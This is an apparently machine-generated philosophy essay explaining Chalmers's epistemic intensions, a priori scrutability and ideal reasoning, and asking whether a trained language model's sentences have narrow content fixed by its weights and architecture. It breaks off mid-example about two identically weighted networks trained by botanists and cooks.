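# Epistemic Intensions and Ideal Reasoning for Trained Neural Networks

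## What are scrutability and epistemic intensions?

An epistemic intension is a kind of content, or meaning, that the philosopher David Chalmers assigns to thoughts. It is roughly the way a thought's truth depends on what the actual world turns out to be like. For example, the thought "there is water in my pool" is true on some hypotheses about the world and false on others. Chalmers holds that the thinker could in principle sort the hypotheses into these two groups by reasoning, without collecting more evidence, and the epistemic intension is the result. He developed the idea for human beings. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, also give verdicts on real and imaginary situations that users describe, which raises the question of whether their sentences have epistemic intensions and, if so, what determines them.

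A claim is *a priori* when one can justify it without relying on experience, however one came to believe it. A schoolchild may learn from a teacher that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but a proof exists, so the claim is a priori. *Scrutability* is the thesis that good enough reasoning could reach all truths from a limited class of base truths. Epistemic intensions depend on something like scrutability. If no amount of information and reasoning could settle whether there is water in the pool, we couldn't sort scenarios by whether the pool has water in them.

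### From Laplace's demon to a priori scrutability

*Constructing the World* (Chalmers 2012) starts from a passage by the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could analyse all of it. For this intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". The demon could know today, for example, who will win tomorrow's election.

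Laplace's version of the claim is very doubtful. Quantum mechanics seems to leave several futures open even when the laws and the present state are fixed. Many philosophers argue that complete physical knowledge would not tell a demon who had never experienced colour what it is like to see red, and no objective history of the universe, even a complete one, would tell the demon that today is Tuesday. Chalmers responds by giving the demon more information: the layout of matter across all of space and time, facts about conscious experience, and the demon's own location. If this still leaves gaps in mathematics or morality, he can add principles for those too.

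The base must be small, or the thesis becomes trivial. Chalmers therefore requires a "compact" class of truths, one that uses only a small number of families of expressions. Fewer than ten or so families would be ideal, and more than a hundred would be too many. He also excludes tricks such as coding every truth into a single number. *Inferential scrutability* is the thesis that there is a compact class of truths such that a demon who knew all of them could come to know every other truth.

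A demon who knows our world has to live in it, however, which causes problems. If our world contains no demons, no demon could know that truth. A demon inside the universe would also need a mind as complex as the whole universe, and it could predict its own next action and then do something else. Chalmers therefore places the demon outside our world and has it reason hypothetically. According to *conditional scrutability*, there is a compact class of truths such that, for any truth *p*, the demon could know that if the truths in the class hold, then *p*. The demon might still rely on background knowledge from perception or testimony to make these judgements. *A priori scrutability* says that the demon could know all of these conditionals a priori, without such knowledge. The theory of content relies on this version.

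The base that Chalmers defends at greatest length has the name PQTI, after its four parts. Donaldson (2014), in a review of *Constructing the World*, sets them out along these lines:

- P, for physics: the truths of fundamental physics, together with truths about the size, shape and motion of larger objects.
- Q, for qualia: truths about what it is like to be each conscious subject.
- T, for "that's all": a single statement that P, Q and I leave nothing out.
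- I, for indexicals: truths that locate the thinker, saying who "I" am and when "now" is.

The base fails without the "that's all" clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives the example of the truth that there are no ghosts, which does not follow from any list of particles and experiences unless we add that the list is complete.

To argue that everything else follows from PQTI, Chalmers imagines a Cosmoscope, a device that stores all the information in the base and makes it usable. The user can zoom in on any region of the world, undergo any experience that Q describes, and simulate what would have happened if things had gone differently. A reasonably intelligent user could find out who Jack the Ripper was. Chalmers argues that such a user could also find out any other ordinary truth, and then considers harder truths, such as those of mathematics and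 morality, case by case.

That argument supports only conditional scrutability, since the user may be drawing on past experience. Donaldson reconstructs the step to a priori scrutability as follows. Let E sum up all of the user's evidence, and suppose that E helps the user to know "if PQTI, then S". The user can then know "if E and PQTI, then S", and this knowledge no longer rests on E, because E is now a supposition. But a Cosmoscope would have supplied everything in E anyway, so E is redundant, and the user can know "if PQTI, then S" a priori. Donaldson finds the case for moving the evidence into the "if" clause powerful, but he recognises that critics might object that nobody can suspend judgement about all their evidence at once, or that some good methods of reasoning do not work under a supposition.

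Other readers have broader doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody could derive "Anand is a chess player" from microphysics in practice, so the thesis is about what is derivable in principle. Raatikainen argues in *Chalmers and Semantics* that the programme rests on strong philosophical assumptions and that its reasoning is somewhat circular in places. These are serious worries about the full thesis, but an account of content can do without PQTI in particular. It also needs descriptions of other ways the world might have turned out, because a thought's content concerns those too and PQTI describes only the actual world. In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, Chalmers therefore states a generalized thesis that there is a limited vocabulary such that any sentence that cannot be ruled out a priori follows from some description in that vocabulary that also cannot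 be ruled out a priori. Chalmers has to argue for this separately, since a compact description of the actual world does not guarantee one for every other case.

### Scenarios and canonical descriptions

A *scenario* is a maximally specific way the world might be that a priori reasoning cannot rule out, including who the thinker is and what time it is. *The Nature of Epistemic Space* explains that "Australia might win the next Ashes series" corresponds to many scenarios, in which Australia win in different ways, so it is not specific enough to be a scenario itself. A thinker who knew nothing would have to treat every scenario as possible, and each thing they learned would rule some out.

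The standard example is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imagined planet just like Earth except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its lakes is the compound XYZ instead of H₂O. Chemistry rules out XYZ in our own lakes, but a priori reasoning does not, so there is a scenario in which our lakes contain it.

*The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) uses a variant of the case to show why scenarios include the thinker's location. If one universe contained both planets, a thinker could know every objective fact about it and still be unable to say whether water is H₂O or XYZ, because they wouldn't know which planet is home. Chalmers often models a scenario as a possible world with one individual and one time marked at its "centre". Elsewhere he builds scenarios out of sentences alone. The choice between these models matters in disputes over what is metaphysically possible, but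 it hardly affects the questions about networks.

A thinker can consider a scenario only through some description, and the choice of words can change the verdict. Donaldson illustrates this with woodchucks and groundhogs, which are the same animal. A speaker who mistakenly believes they are two species is told that there are three woodchucks in a field, and says that the field contains woodchucks. If the same field is instead described as having three groundhogs in it, the speaker denies that it contains woodchucks.

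To prevent this, Chalmers requires a *canonical description*, which is a complete description of the scenario in terms whose meaning does not vary with the thinker's surroundings, plus words such as "I" and "now". This excludes "water", most proper names, and terms for natural kinds such as "woodchuck". A description D is complete if D is possible a priori and settles every sentence S, meaning that "D and S" and "D and not S" are never both possible a priori.

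### Verification and the epistemic intension

Chalmers says that a scenario W *verifies* a thought T when the conditional "if D, then S" is a priori, where D is the canonical description of W and S is a sentence that expresses T. This is the material conditional, which is false only if D is true and S is false. The justification must also be conclusive, as a proof is, so a run of favourable examples is not enough. W *falsifies* T when accepting D rules T out in the same way.

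The *epistemic intension* of T is then a function from scenarios to truth values:

- It is true at W if "if D, then S" is a priori.
- It is false at W if "if D, then not S" is a priori.
- It is indeterminate at W if neither conditional is a priori, as may happen with vague words such as "tall".

Whether T is true at W depends on the relation between the hypothesis that W is actual and the thought that the thinker has here and now. Chalmers warns against asking instead what T would amount to if someone had the thought inside W, since the thought need not occur in W at all. For example, "Someone is thinking" is false at a scenario that contains no thoughts, even though nobody there could think it. "I am a philosopher" is true at a scenario with Immanuel Kant at its centre, whatever Kant is thinking about.

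The thinker also doesn't need a definition of the words involved. Chalmers illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has just sold the Ford, but Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet readers judge that it isn't knowledge. They can judge this even though philosophers have never found a definition of "knowledge" that survives all counterexamples, despite proposing some with fourteen clauses. An intension captures the verdicts on cases, whether or not a short rule lies behind them. It is therefore a better candidate than a definition for the content of a neural network's words, since nobody expects to find an explicit definition of "knowledge" inside a network.

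### The water example

Philosophers more often work with another function, the *subjunctive intension*. Here we take the facts about the actual world as settled and ask what would have been the case if things had been different. Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that "water", as we use it, refers to H₂O even when we talk about other possible worlds. On this view, if our lakes had contained XYZ, they would have contained something that looked like water but was not water.

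The two ways of asking give different answers in ordinary English. *If it turns out that* the liquid in the lakes is XYZ, then water is XYZ. But *if the liquid in the lakes had been* XYZ, water would still have been H₂O. The table below shows the results for a thinker on Earth. In the subjunctive rows, each case is treated as a counterfactual world and its centre is ignored.

| | H₂O scenario | XYZ scenario |
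|---|---|---|
| What "water" picks out: epistemic intension | H₂O | XYZ |
| What "water" picks out: subjunctive intension | H₂O | H₂O |
| "Water is H₂O": epistemic intension | true | false |
| "Water is H₂O": subjunctive intension | true | true |

The epistemic intension of "water" roughly picks out the main clear, drinkable liquid in the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers stresses that this is only an approximation, and that the real intension is whatever we get by considering the scenarios one at a time.

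For a twin of the thinker who grew up on Twin Earth, the subjunctive rows would change, with "water" picking out XYZ in both columns. The epistemic rows would stay as they are. Chalmers takes this pattern as a sign that epistemic intensions are *narrow content*, meaning content that any intrinsic duplicate of the thinker would share. (In Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, the corresponding terms are "primary" and "secondary" intension.)

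The distinction also explains how an identity statement can be informative. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. On Kripke's view, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every counterfactual world, just as "Hesperus is Hesperus" is, so the two sentences have the same subjunctive intension. But in some scenarios, the bright objects in the evening and morning skies are different bodies. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is false in those scenarios, so someone who learns that it is true can rule them out, while learning that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is true rules out no scenarios.

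Mathematical truths, like "Hesperus is Hesperus", have epistemic intensions that are true at every scenario. This is because if S is a priori, then "if D, then S" is a priori whatever D describes. The same holds for "2 + 2 = 4", "pi is irrational", and theorems that nobody has proved, provided that a proof is possible. Donaldson gives the example of adding two five-digit numbers. "87,467 + 12,883 = 100,350" is true at every scenario, although many competent speakers, asked to check it repeatedly, would sometimes say that it is false. Their mistakes don't affect the intension, because Chalmers's theory ties it to how the speaker *should* respond.

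On this account, all mathematical truths have the same epistemic intension, so a difficult proof looks as trivial as a one-line inference. Jago objects in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space* that people gain information from logical inference, and that this gain is hard to represent with a space of a priori possibilities. Chalmers accepts that epistemic intensions cannot capture step-by-step deduction, and suggests that a finer-grained kind of content might.

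### How a language model produces text

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's *architecture* specifies which operations happen, in what order, and on how many numbers. The *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that the operations use and that training adjusts little by little. These adjustments make the model better at predicting text and, in later stages, at producing answers that earn a high score. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

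A *forward pass* is one run of the computation, which takes the tokens so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take at once. Apart from rounding differences between machines, the same weights and architecture give the same probabilities for the same input, wherever the model runs and whoever is using it.

Whoever runs the model chooses a *decoding rule*, which turns the model's probabilities into tokens. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" a probability of 30%. If the rule always picks the most likely token, the model will answer "yes" every time, but if the rule draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the model will answer "no" in about three runs out of ten. The chosen token is then added to the input for another forward pass, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

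Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next pass, as with any other text the model generates. The extra text lets a model carry out calculations that do not fit into a single pass, but it also creates more chances for error. The *reasoning budget* is the amount of intermediate text or computation that the model may use before it answers.

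From here on, "the network" means the weights plus the architecture. It excludes the prompt, the decoding rule and the reasoning budget. Whoever runs the network chooses these, so two people can get different answers from the same network.

### The word "ideally"

Chalmers applies his definitions to sentences as well as thoughts, so we can apply them to a network's sentences without first deciding whether it has thoughts. For example, if a network uses "water" much as we do, the epistemic intension of its sentence "water is H₂O" should be false in the XYZ scenario.

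In Chalmers's account, a scenario falsifies the sentence when *ideal reasoning* leads from the scenario's description to the sentence's denial, so the network's actual answer is not enough to make the sentence false. Ideal reasoning is reasoning free of the thinker's limits of memory, time and accuracy (Chalmers also calls this "idealized reflection"). No network reasons like that. A canonical description of even a small universe would overflow any context window, long calculations sometimes go wrong, and every run stops at some limit. So the intension has to consist of the verdicts that the network would reach if it reasoned ideally. Either the weights and architecture already determine those verdicts, or the word "ideally" brings in facts that the weights and architecture do not contain.

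## What does Chalmers mean by ideal reasoning?

Ideal reasoning removes the limits of memory, time and accuracy. It also removes limits on finding proofs, since a thinker may make no mistakes and still never find the proof it needs. If Chalmers kept any of these limits, they would distort the epistemic intension.

### The limits that ideal reasoning removes

Memory matters because the canonical description, D, covers a whole scenario, and a short summary may not be enough. Chalmers points out that short descriptions work better for showing that somebody lacks knowledge than for showing that they have it. The story about Smith, Jones and the Ford takes only a few sentences, but readers can tell from it that Smith lacks knowledge, because a belief that rests solely on a false belief isn't knowledge, whatever else is going on. There may be no short description that guarantees that somebody *does*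 know something, since further facts could undermine the person's justification. Only a very long description would then settle the matter, and in the limit it would have to specify the whole scenario.

Time matters because the reasoning from D to S can be long. If D describes an election by the positions of particles, a thinker has to work out which particles make up the voters and the ballots before concluding who won. If "a priori" meant "justifiable within a human lifetime", then "the left-wing candidate won" would be indeterminate at almost every scenario, even where the result was clear.

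Chalmers's theory uses the answer that speakers are in a position to reach with enough rational reflection, because their actual verdicts can contain errors, as when they get a five-digit sum wrong. In his lecture slides *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers calls this a "normative idealization". One slide treats 68 + 57 as 115, when the sum is 125. On his theory, such a slip doesn't change what "68 + 57" picks out, even when Chalmers uses it.

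A thinker can fail to find a proof without making an error. Mathematicians had no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries, and those who suspended judgement about it were reasoning well. But the theorem was a priori all along because a proof was possible, so its epistemic intension was true at every scenario.

Ideal reasoning also determines which descriptions count as scenarios. For example, a barn might be described as containing 87,467 red apples, 12,883 green apples and no others, for a total of 100,351. The total is one too high, so a priori reasoning rules the description out, though most readers would miss the error. Other contradictions are much harder to find, so a thinker with limited reasoning ability would accept many impossible descriptions.

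The idealization doesn't give the reasoner any information about the world beyond D or change the original thinker's concepts. Replacing a particular speaker's concept with a better one would not help us find out what that speaker means by "water".

### The Cosmoscope as an aid to imagination

The Cosmoscope, in effect a supercomputer joined to a virtual-reality machine, makes this kind of reasoning easier to picture. deRosset (2015), in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World*, describes how someone could use it to find out whether tomorrow will be hotter than today. If the user knows that the temperature of air is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, they can have the device compare the averages for the two days. Otherwise, they can watch the scientists who discovered this and have the device check their reasoning.

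The device supplies the memory and most of the speed. It does less to prevent error, since the user still has to judge whether a scene on the display is a case of something such as knowledge or murder, and can judge badly. deRosset therefore assumes that the user is an ideal reasoner who is otherwise ordinary.

Even an ideal user may face a gap, because the Cosmoscope gives no information about non-physical substances. Everything it displays is compatible with a hidden "caloric fluid" that plays the role of temperature better than molecular motion does. Chalmers uses the "that's all" clause to exclude ghosts, but deRosset argues that the clause doesn't exclude caloric fluid in the same way. To dismiss the fluid, the user has to assume that the causes of warmth have a simple structure. Chalmers answers that PQTI describes a simple world, and deRosset replies that a world with the fluid added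 would be fairly simple too.

A better "that's all" clause might close the gap, as deRosset acknowledges. If it doesn't, ideal reasoning has to include some preference for simple explanations. Nobody acquires such a preference just by gaining memory and making fewer mistakes, so we would need to know which inferences are good as well as which limits to remove.

### Three readings of the definition

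Chalmers words the idealization in different ways. There are at least three readings of what it takes for "if D, then S" to be a priori:

- The thinker would accept it after becoming an ideal reasoner.
- It is possible for someone to justify it by reasoning alone.
- There is a *warrant* for it, meaning a justification that exists whether or not the thinker can find or use it.

Chalmers suggests the ideal-thinker reading in *Constructing the World*, where intensions mirror speakers' "idealized judgments". The possible-justification reading fits *The Components of Content*, where Chalmers asks only for "a possible reasoning process" that conclusively justifies the thought. In the *Glossary*, Chalmers defines "a priori" in terms of what someone can know with justification independent of experience, and gives the warrant version in brackets as an alternative.

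For a sum like 57 + 65 = 122, all three readings give the same result. They can come apart for a theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are atoms in the universe. On the ideal-thinker reading, the theorem is a priori only if the improved thinker could get through such a proof. On the possible-justification reading, it depends on whether "possible" means possible under our laws of physics or possible in some wider sense. On the warrant reading, the proof is a warrant even if nobody could ever write it down. (Truths that a given set of axioms cannot prove at any length are harder still.)

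In *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt*, a short chapter of *Constructing the World*, Chalmers (2012) treats norms or warrants as more fundamental than ideal reasoners. One reason is that becoming an ideal reasoner would change some of the facts the thinker is reasoning about, so an ideal reasoner might hold some beliefs as a side effect of the idealization. An ideal version of me might be very confident that it was an ideal reasoner, but it would be irrational for me to be confident that I am one. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) gives a similar example. Any ideal reasoner might be confident that there are conscious beings who cannot remember making a cognitive error, but this doesn't mean everyone ought to believe it.

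Chalmers also doubts that a perfectly ideal reasoner could exist. There may be only a series of better and better reasoners, just as there are larger and larger numbers but no largest one. If so, it is unclear what it means to ask what a thinker would conclude after becoming ideal. A norm doesn't have this problem. Christensen compares rational ideals to efficiency in cars. No car could be perfectly efficient, but we can still say what efficiency is and which cars have more of it. Christensen also doesn't think that being met by an ideal reasoner is what makes a standard a rational ideal. We need the standard first to say which reasoners are ideal.

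These reasons also apply to networks, but there the ideal-thinker reading has an extra difficulty. An engineer would have to change a network's weights or architecture to make it an ideal reasoner. There are many ways to do this, and some would also change how the network uses "water". The warrant reading doesn't require us to choose an improved network, but it leaves open where the norms that define good justification come from.

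### John and the anti-arithmetic drug

Some truths about a thinker give it reason to distrust its own reasoning. Chalmers gives the example of John, who may have taken a drug that ruins people's arithmetic. Let M be "57 + 65 = 122", and let U be "my judgements about M have at most a 50% chance of being correct". A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.

If John learns that he has taken the drug, and so learns U, it seems irrational for him to remain sure of M. His credence in M should be at most 0.5, even though M is true. The same limit applies if John hasn't taken the drug but asks himself what to think on the supposition that he has. He cannot completely rule out U, so he gives a little credence to possibilities in which U is true, and within those he has no good reason to favour M over its negation. In symbols, cr(M | U) ≤ 0.5, where cr(M | U) is the rational credence in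 M on the supposition of U. According to Chalmers, an ideal reasoner would be in the same position, because it too would have to allow some tiny chance that it had just taken such a drug.

This threatens conditional scrutability, the thesis that for every truth *p*, an ideal reasoner could know that if the base truths hold, then *p*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some people really are unreliable at arithmetic, so U is true of them.
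2. If PQTI is a sufficient base, U follows from it, so cr(U | PQTI) = 1.
3. PQTI seems to contain nothing else that would change the verdict on M, so cr(M | PQTI) ≤ 0.5.
4. M is true, so there is a truth that is not conditionally scrutable from PQTI.

One reply is to add M to the base, but the same problem arises for all the other truths of arithmetic, so the base would have to grow considerably. There could also be a drug that disrupts all reasoning, including the reasoning from the base to everything else.

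Chalmers thinks that it is irrational to be certain of M while accepting that one's judgement about M is unreliable, much as it is odd to say "It is raining, and my judgement that it is raining is unreliable". So an ideal reasoner who accepts U can't just work out the sum and be certain of M. Chalmers doubts that an ideal reasoner could tell by introspection that it was reasoning well, and so reject U. He adds that this wouldn't help anyway, because we are asking what to believe *supposing* U, and a supposition overrides any evidence that conflicts with it.

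### Reasoning that ignores self-doubt

Chalmers solves this by separating two kinds of rational principle. Ordinary principles of inference support M, since we use them to add 57 and 65. A *level-crossing principle* restrains one's beliefs about other subjects on the basis of beliefs about one's own abilities. In John's case, the level-crossing principle requires him to suspend judgement about M, and it outweighs the ordinary principles.

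Chalmers imagines a thinker, Achilles, who sometimes reasons without any level-crossing principles. Achilles may believe "I am unreliable about arithmetic" and still do arithmetic with full confidence. Chalmers calls this *insulated* reasoning. But if Achilles believes that he has taken a pill that makes all his mathematical beliefs false, and notices that he believes Fermat's Last Theorem, he could still infer by ordinary logic that the theorem is false. Chalmers therefore stipulates that Achilles cannot introspect or perceive while reasoning in this way. Perception is excluded because he could otherwise work out his beliefs by watching his own behaviour.

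Although insulated reasoning is irrational in a limited sense, it would lead Achilles to at least as many truths as reasoning with level-crossing principles, and to more when he has misleading evidence against his own reasoning. This assumes that he is otherwise fully rational and consults no new evidence. Chalmers defines conditional scrutability in terms of the credence that would be rational with level-crossing principles set aside. John's insulated credence in M given U can be 1, so the argument against conditional scrutability fails.

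After John takes the drug, there is still a warrant for believing that 57 + 65 = 122, because a proof still exists, but he isn't in a position to use it. Chalmers raises the possibility that every warrant is like this, so that self-doubt affects what it is rational to believe but never what there is warrant to believe. He leaves the question open.

A priori scrutability faces a smaller threat. "If D, then M" is still a priori for any D, including one on which the speaker has taken the drug. Self-doubt could at most take away certainty. Losing certainty would still matter for epistemic intensions, which require conclusive justification, because Chalmers counts a warrant as conclusive only if it supports certainty. He suggests it may be best to call a sentence a priori when there is a conclusive, insulated, a priori warrant for it.

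### Doubts about logic

Christensen shows that self-doubt affects even our confidence in logical truths. Suppose a logician proves a theorem and checks the proof several times. It would still be unwise to bet a house against a nickel that the proof is correct. Then a trusted colleague reports that the logician's friend has been drugging people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and most of them notice no symptom except sweaty palms. The logician's palms are sweaty. It would be irrational for the logician to remain certain of the theorem, even if the proof is flawless and the logician is among the immune 1%.

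A milder doubt lowers the logician's credence in the theorem by less. Suppose the logician has a credence of 0.01 in being unreliable about logic, and that their credence in the theorem is 0.5 if they are unreliable and 1 if they are reliable. Their overall credence in the theorem is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. This is still below the credence of 1 that standard theories of rational credence require in every logical truth.

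Christensen argues that a flawless reasoner with limited information would have the same problem. A perfect record up to now doesn't rule out a first mistake today, and some impairments are impossible to notice from the inside. The reasoner also couldn't prove 10,000 theorems and then use those theorems as evidence that it had been right 10,000 times, which would be like checking a fuel gauge against its own reading.

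Three ideals are in tension here: respecting logic, fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, and letting one's views about one's own reliability shape one's other beliefs. Christensen keeps all three. He proposes studying what logic requires by imagining reasoners who ignore self-doubt, but admits that such reasoners are not ideally rational. This is very close to Chalmers's insulated idealization. So the "ideal reasoning" behind epistemic intensions meets some ideals at the expense of another, and is not the best reasoning overall.

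Christensen recognises that the method has a drawback. Once we set self-doubt aside, the theorem has probability 1 whatever the evidence, so we can't model how the news about Jocko should reduce the logician's confidence. This is a serious gap in a theory of evidence, but it is harmless in a theory of content because the news about Jocko has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

Smithies, in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, denies that the ideals conflict. On this view, ideal rationality requires certainty of every logical truth, and each logical truth itself provides justification for believing it. Evidence about drugs can't defeat that justification, but it can prevent a fallible thinker from using it. Someone who guesses a theorem has the same justification available as someone who proves it, but only the second person's belief rests on good reasoning. After hearing about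 Jocko, the logician can no longer hold the belief in a way that is sensitive enough to the difference between good and bad proofs. The logician should therefore refuse the bet by ordinary standards of rationality, which allow for human limits, but accept it by ideal standards.

Smithies uses an argument from Christensen's earlier work to explain why ideal reasoning requires certainty about every logical truth but not about every empirical truth. Kelly knows that she is near a bear cub and that anyone near a bear cub is in danger, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry knows that it is dangerous to be near bear cubs, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. A reasoner with no failures like Kelly's would be certain of all logical truths. That reasoner could still be ignorant of empirical facts, as Cherry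 is, because such ignorance is not a defect of reasoning.

I find this a persuasive reason to treat logic differently from empirical matters, but Smithies argues only for logic and leaves other a priori truths for later work. Chalmers's epistemic intensions also require conclusive warrants for conditionals about water, knowledge and chairs. It is less obvious that facts about what counts as a chair can justify beliefs in the way that logical facts might.

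### When a network learns that it makes errors

Suppose a weak network gets half of its two-digit additions wrong, and a user truthfully tells it so before asking whether 57 + 65 is 122. (Stronger networks raise the same issue with longer calculations.) If the network has no way to check the sum, its credence should be about 0.5 according to level-crossing principles, and "I can't be sure" is a sensible reply. But if the network uses the numerals as we do, the epistemic intension of its sentence "57 + 65 = 122" is still true at every scenario. A researcher would therefore be wrong to take the hedged reply as a sign of indeterminate content, because the network is responding sensibly to evidence that its arithmetic is unreliable.

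The problem arises whatever the user puts in the prompt. A canonical description is complete, so a description of the actual world centred on this network implies that the network is bad at arithmetic. Any reasoner that took the description as true of itself would have reason to doubt every verdict that involved a calculation, including who won an election. Epistemic intensions for networks therefore need the insulated idealization even at the actual scenario.

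A user cannot create insulated ideal reasoning by telling the network to ignore doubts about its abilities, because the instruction might remove the hedging but would not correct the errors. Chalmers's argument that insulation does no harm applies only to a thinker who is otherwise fully rational. A network that is wrong half of the time would state more of its false answers with confidence.

A further difficulty is that a network that writes out its reasoning takes its earlier steps as input, whereas Achilles cannot observe his own conclusions. If the prompt states that all of the network's sums are false and the network has just written "122", it can validly infer that the answer is something else. An insulated version would have to use the written line as a step in the calculation without also treating it as evidence about its own beliefs.

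None of this affects the warrant, because the same proof that 57 + 65 = 122 is available as a warrant for John and for every network, whatever its weights. For a sum like this one, the weights don't have to supply the justification, but something still has to make the network's symbols express that sum.

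## What would make an epistemic intension depend only on the weights?

According to Chalmers, a thinker's internal state determines which sum the thinker's symbols express. He argues that epistemic intensions are narrow, meaning that intrinsic duplicates share them. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) say in *Reply to Speaks* that many philosophers regard his programme as the best hope for narrow content. If the argument carries over to networks, two networks with the same weights and architecture cannot differ in the epistemic intensions of their sentences.

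### The argument from duplicates

Chalmers starts with Oscar on Earth and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth, who each think "there is water in my pool". Both should accept this if they suppose that their lakes and pool all contain XYZ, and reject it if they suppose that the lakes contain XYZ but the pool contains H₂O. Chalmers finds the same agreement at every other scenario, and extends it to Vat Oscar, an artificially stimulated brain in a vat.

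Tyler Burge devised a case in which content seems to depend on other people. Bert thinks that arthritis sometimes occurs in the thighs. He is wrong, because his community uses "arthritis" for a disease of the joints. Twin Bert puts his belief in the same words, but he is right, because his community uses "arthritis" for a disease of joints and muscles. Chalmers replies that both use the word to mean whatever their community means by it. Either should give up the belief on learning that his community uses the word only for a disease of the joints, so their epistemic intensions match. The community's usage is part of the scenarios that the intension takes as input, and it doesn't affect which function the intension is. Similarly, a network's phrase "my developer" could pick out whoever trained the system at the centre of a scenario, and two duplicates with different developers could share that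 intension.

Chalmers also gives a general argument. Suppose A and B are duplicates with corresponding thoughts, and each expresses their thought with a sentence S. Let D be the canonical description of a scenario W.

1. Canonical descriptions use neutral terms, so when A and B entertain D, they entertain the same hypothesis, whatever their surroundings.
2. **If ideal reasoning could justify a thought of A's a priori, it could also justify B's corresponding thought a priori, and vice versa.**
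3. W verifies a thought exactly when "if D, then S" is a priori.
4. By premise 1, "if D, then S" expresses corresponding thoughts in A and B. By premise 2, it is a priori for both or for neither.
5. So W verifies both thoughts or neither. The same steps with "not S" show that W falsifies both or neither.
6. This holds for every scenario and every pair of duplicates, so epistemic intensions are narrow.

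D may contain the word "I", but this doesn't undermine premise 1. The word refers to A when A uses it and to B when B uses it, but each supposes that they are the individual at the centre of W.

Premise 2, in bold, is where the idealization enters. If it were only about the answers that A and B actually give, it would be easy to defend for networks, since the same weights and architecture give the same probabilities for the same input. But epistemic intensions also depend on conclusions that neither A nor B ever reaches. Chalmers supports the premise only briefly, suggesting that the relevant rational properties of thoughts are "internally determined". Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object to theories of this kind that saying apriority depends on narrow content is just a roundabout way of saying that apriority is narrow. They seem right that Chalmers's argument depends mainly on this premise.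 The argument is valid, but it establishes its conclusion for networks only if ideal reasoning is defined in a way that makes premise 2 true.

In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) challenge narrow content directly with the case of Mirror Man, a perfectly symmetrical agent. He thinks "that is human" twice at once, about a human on one side and a wax figure on the other. The two thoughts are alike on the inside, but only one is true. The left thought also follows a priori from itself but not from the right one, and narrow content can't explain this if it is the same for both. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) reply in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* that each thought might pick out its object as the cause of *this* experience, and the two experiences are different internal events. The problem is less pressing for language models because they take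 their input in order, so two uses of "that" in one text always have different amounts of text before them.

### What counts as a duplicate network

The philosopher Justin Fisher imagines a species, the pulselings, whose brains work normally only because cosmic rays hit them a hundred times a second. The brains of another species work normally only without the rays. For a moment, a pulseling who is driving could have the same brain state as a member of the other species who is playing the saxophone. They would presumably be thinking about different things. Chalmers accepts this in *Twenty-First Excursus* and responds by requiring duplicates to share their *local dispositions* as well, meaning their dispositions to move from one internal state to the next.

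A file of weights has a similar problem, since two programs that combine the same numbers in different ways can produce completely different text. Duplicate networks must therefore share an architecture too, but they don't need to run on the same kind of chip. Chalmers likewise allows a speaker and a double-sized copy to be twins, provided that they have the same functional organisation and the same conscious experiences. (A definition based on weights has to drop the condition about experience, or assume that the same computation always brings the same experiences.)

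It is less clear what counts as part of a thinker. Chalmers discusses Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook as his memory, so the notebook is arguably part of his mind. Some systems built on language models also save notes and read them later. These notes enter the network through its prompt, so two copies of the network with different notes are still duplicates, but the larger systems that include the notes are not.

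Counting the training history as part of the network would avoid every counterexample to narrowness, because networks with different histories would never be duplicates. But the claim that duplicates share their contents would then be largely uninformative. Bourget and Mendelovici discuss an extreme version of this problem. If a thinker's internal profile could exist in only one possible world, no two possible thoughts would share a profile, and any assignment of contents to thoughts would count as narrow.

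Networks with the same weights can have different histories, most simply when copies of a finished network are given to different users. Different training data can also lead to the same weights, as researchers have found while studying *machine unlearning*, the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) points out that models trained on different datasets need not have different parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that even two datasets with no examples in common can produce identical weights. Different batches of examples can lead to almost the same training step, and because computers store weights with limited precision, weights that are close enough become identical. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), suitable batches are extremely rare in realistic data.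 Their rarity matters to an auditor checking whether a company lied about its training data, but the argument about content only needs such duplicates to be possible.

### Three ways to go beyond the weights

A definition of ideal reasoning can draw on three things besides the weights and architecture:

- **External facts** are contingent facts outside the network, such as its training history or who uses it.
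- **Normative facts** are facts about what good reasoning is. They may hold necessarily.
- **Stipulated choices** are settings that a theorist picks, such as the decoding rule or the reasoning budget.

Suppose networks A and B have the same weights and architecture. Each is given a description of a scenario in which the only bowl contains just a tomato, and each is asked whether "there is fruit in the bowl" is true. If they answer immediately, both give "no" a probability of 60% and "yes" 40%. If they first write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, both answer "yes" in 80% of runs. But botanists trained A and would mark "yes" as correct, while cooks trained B and would mark "no" as correct.

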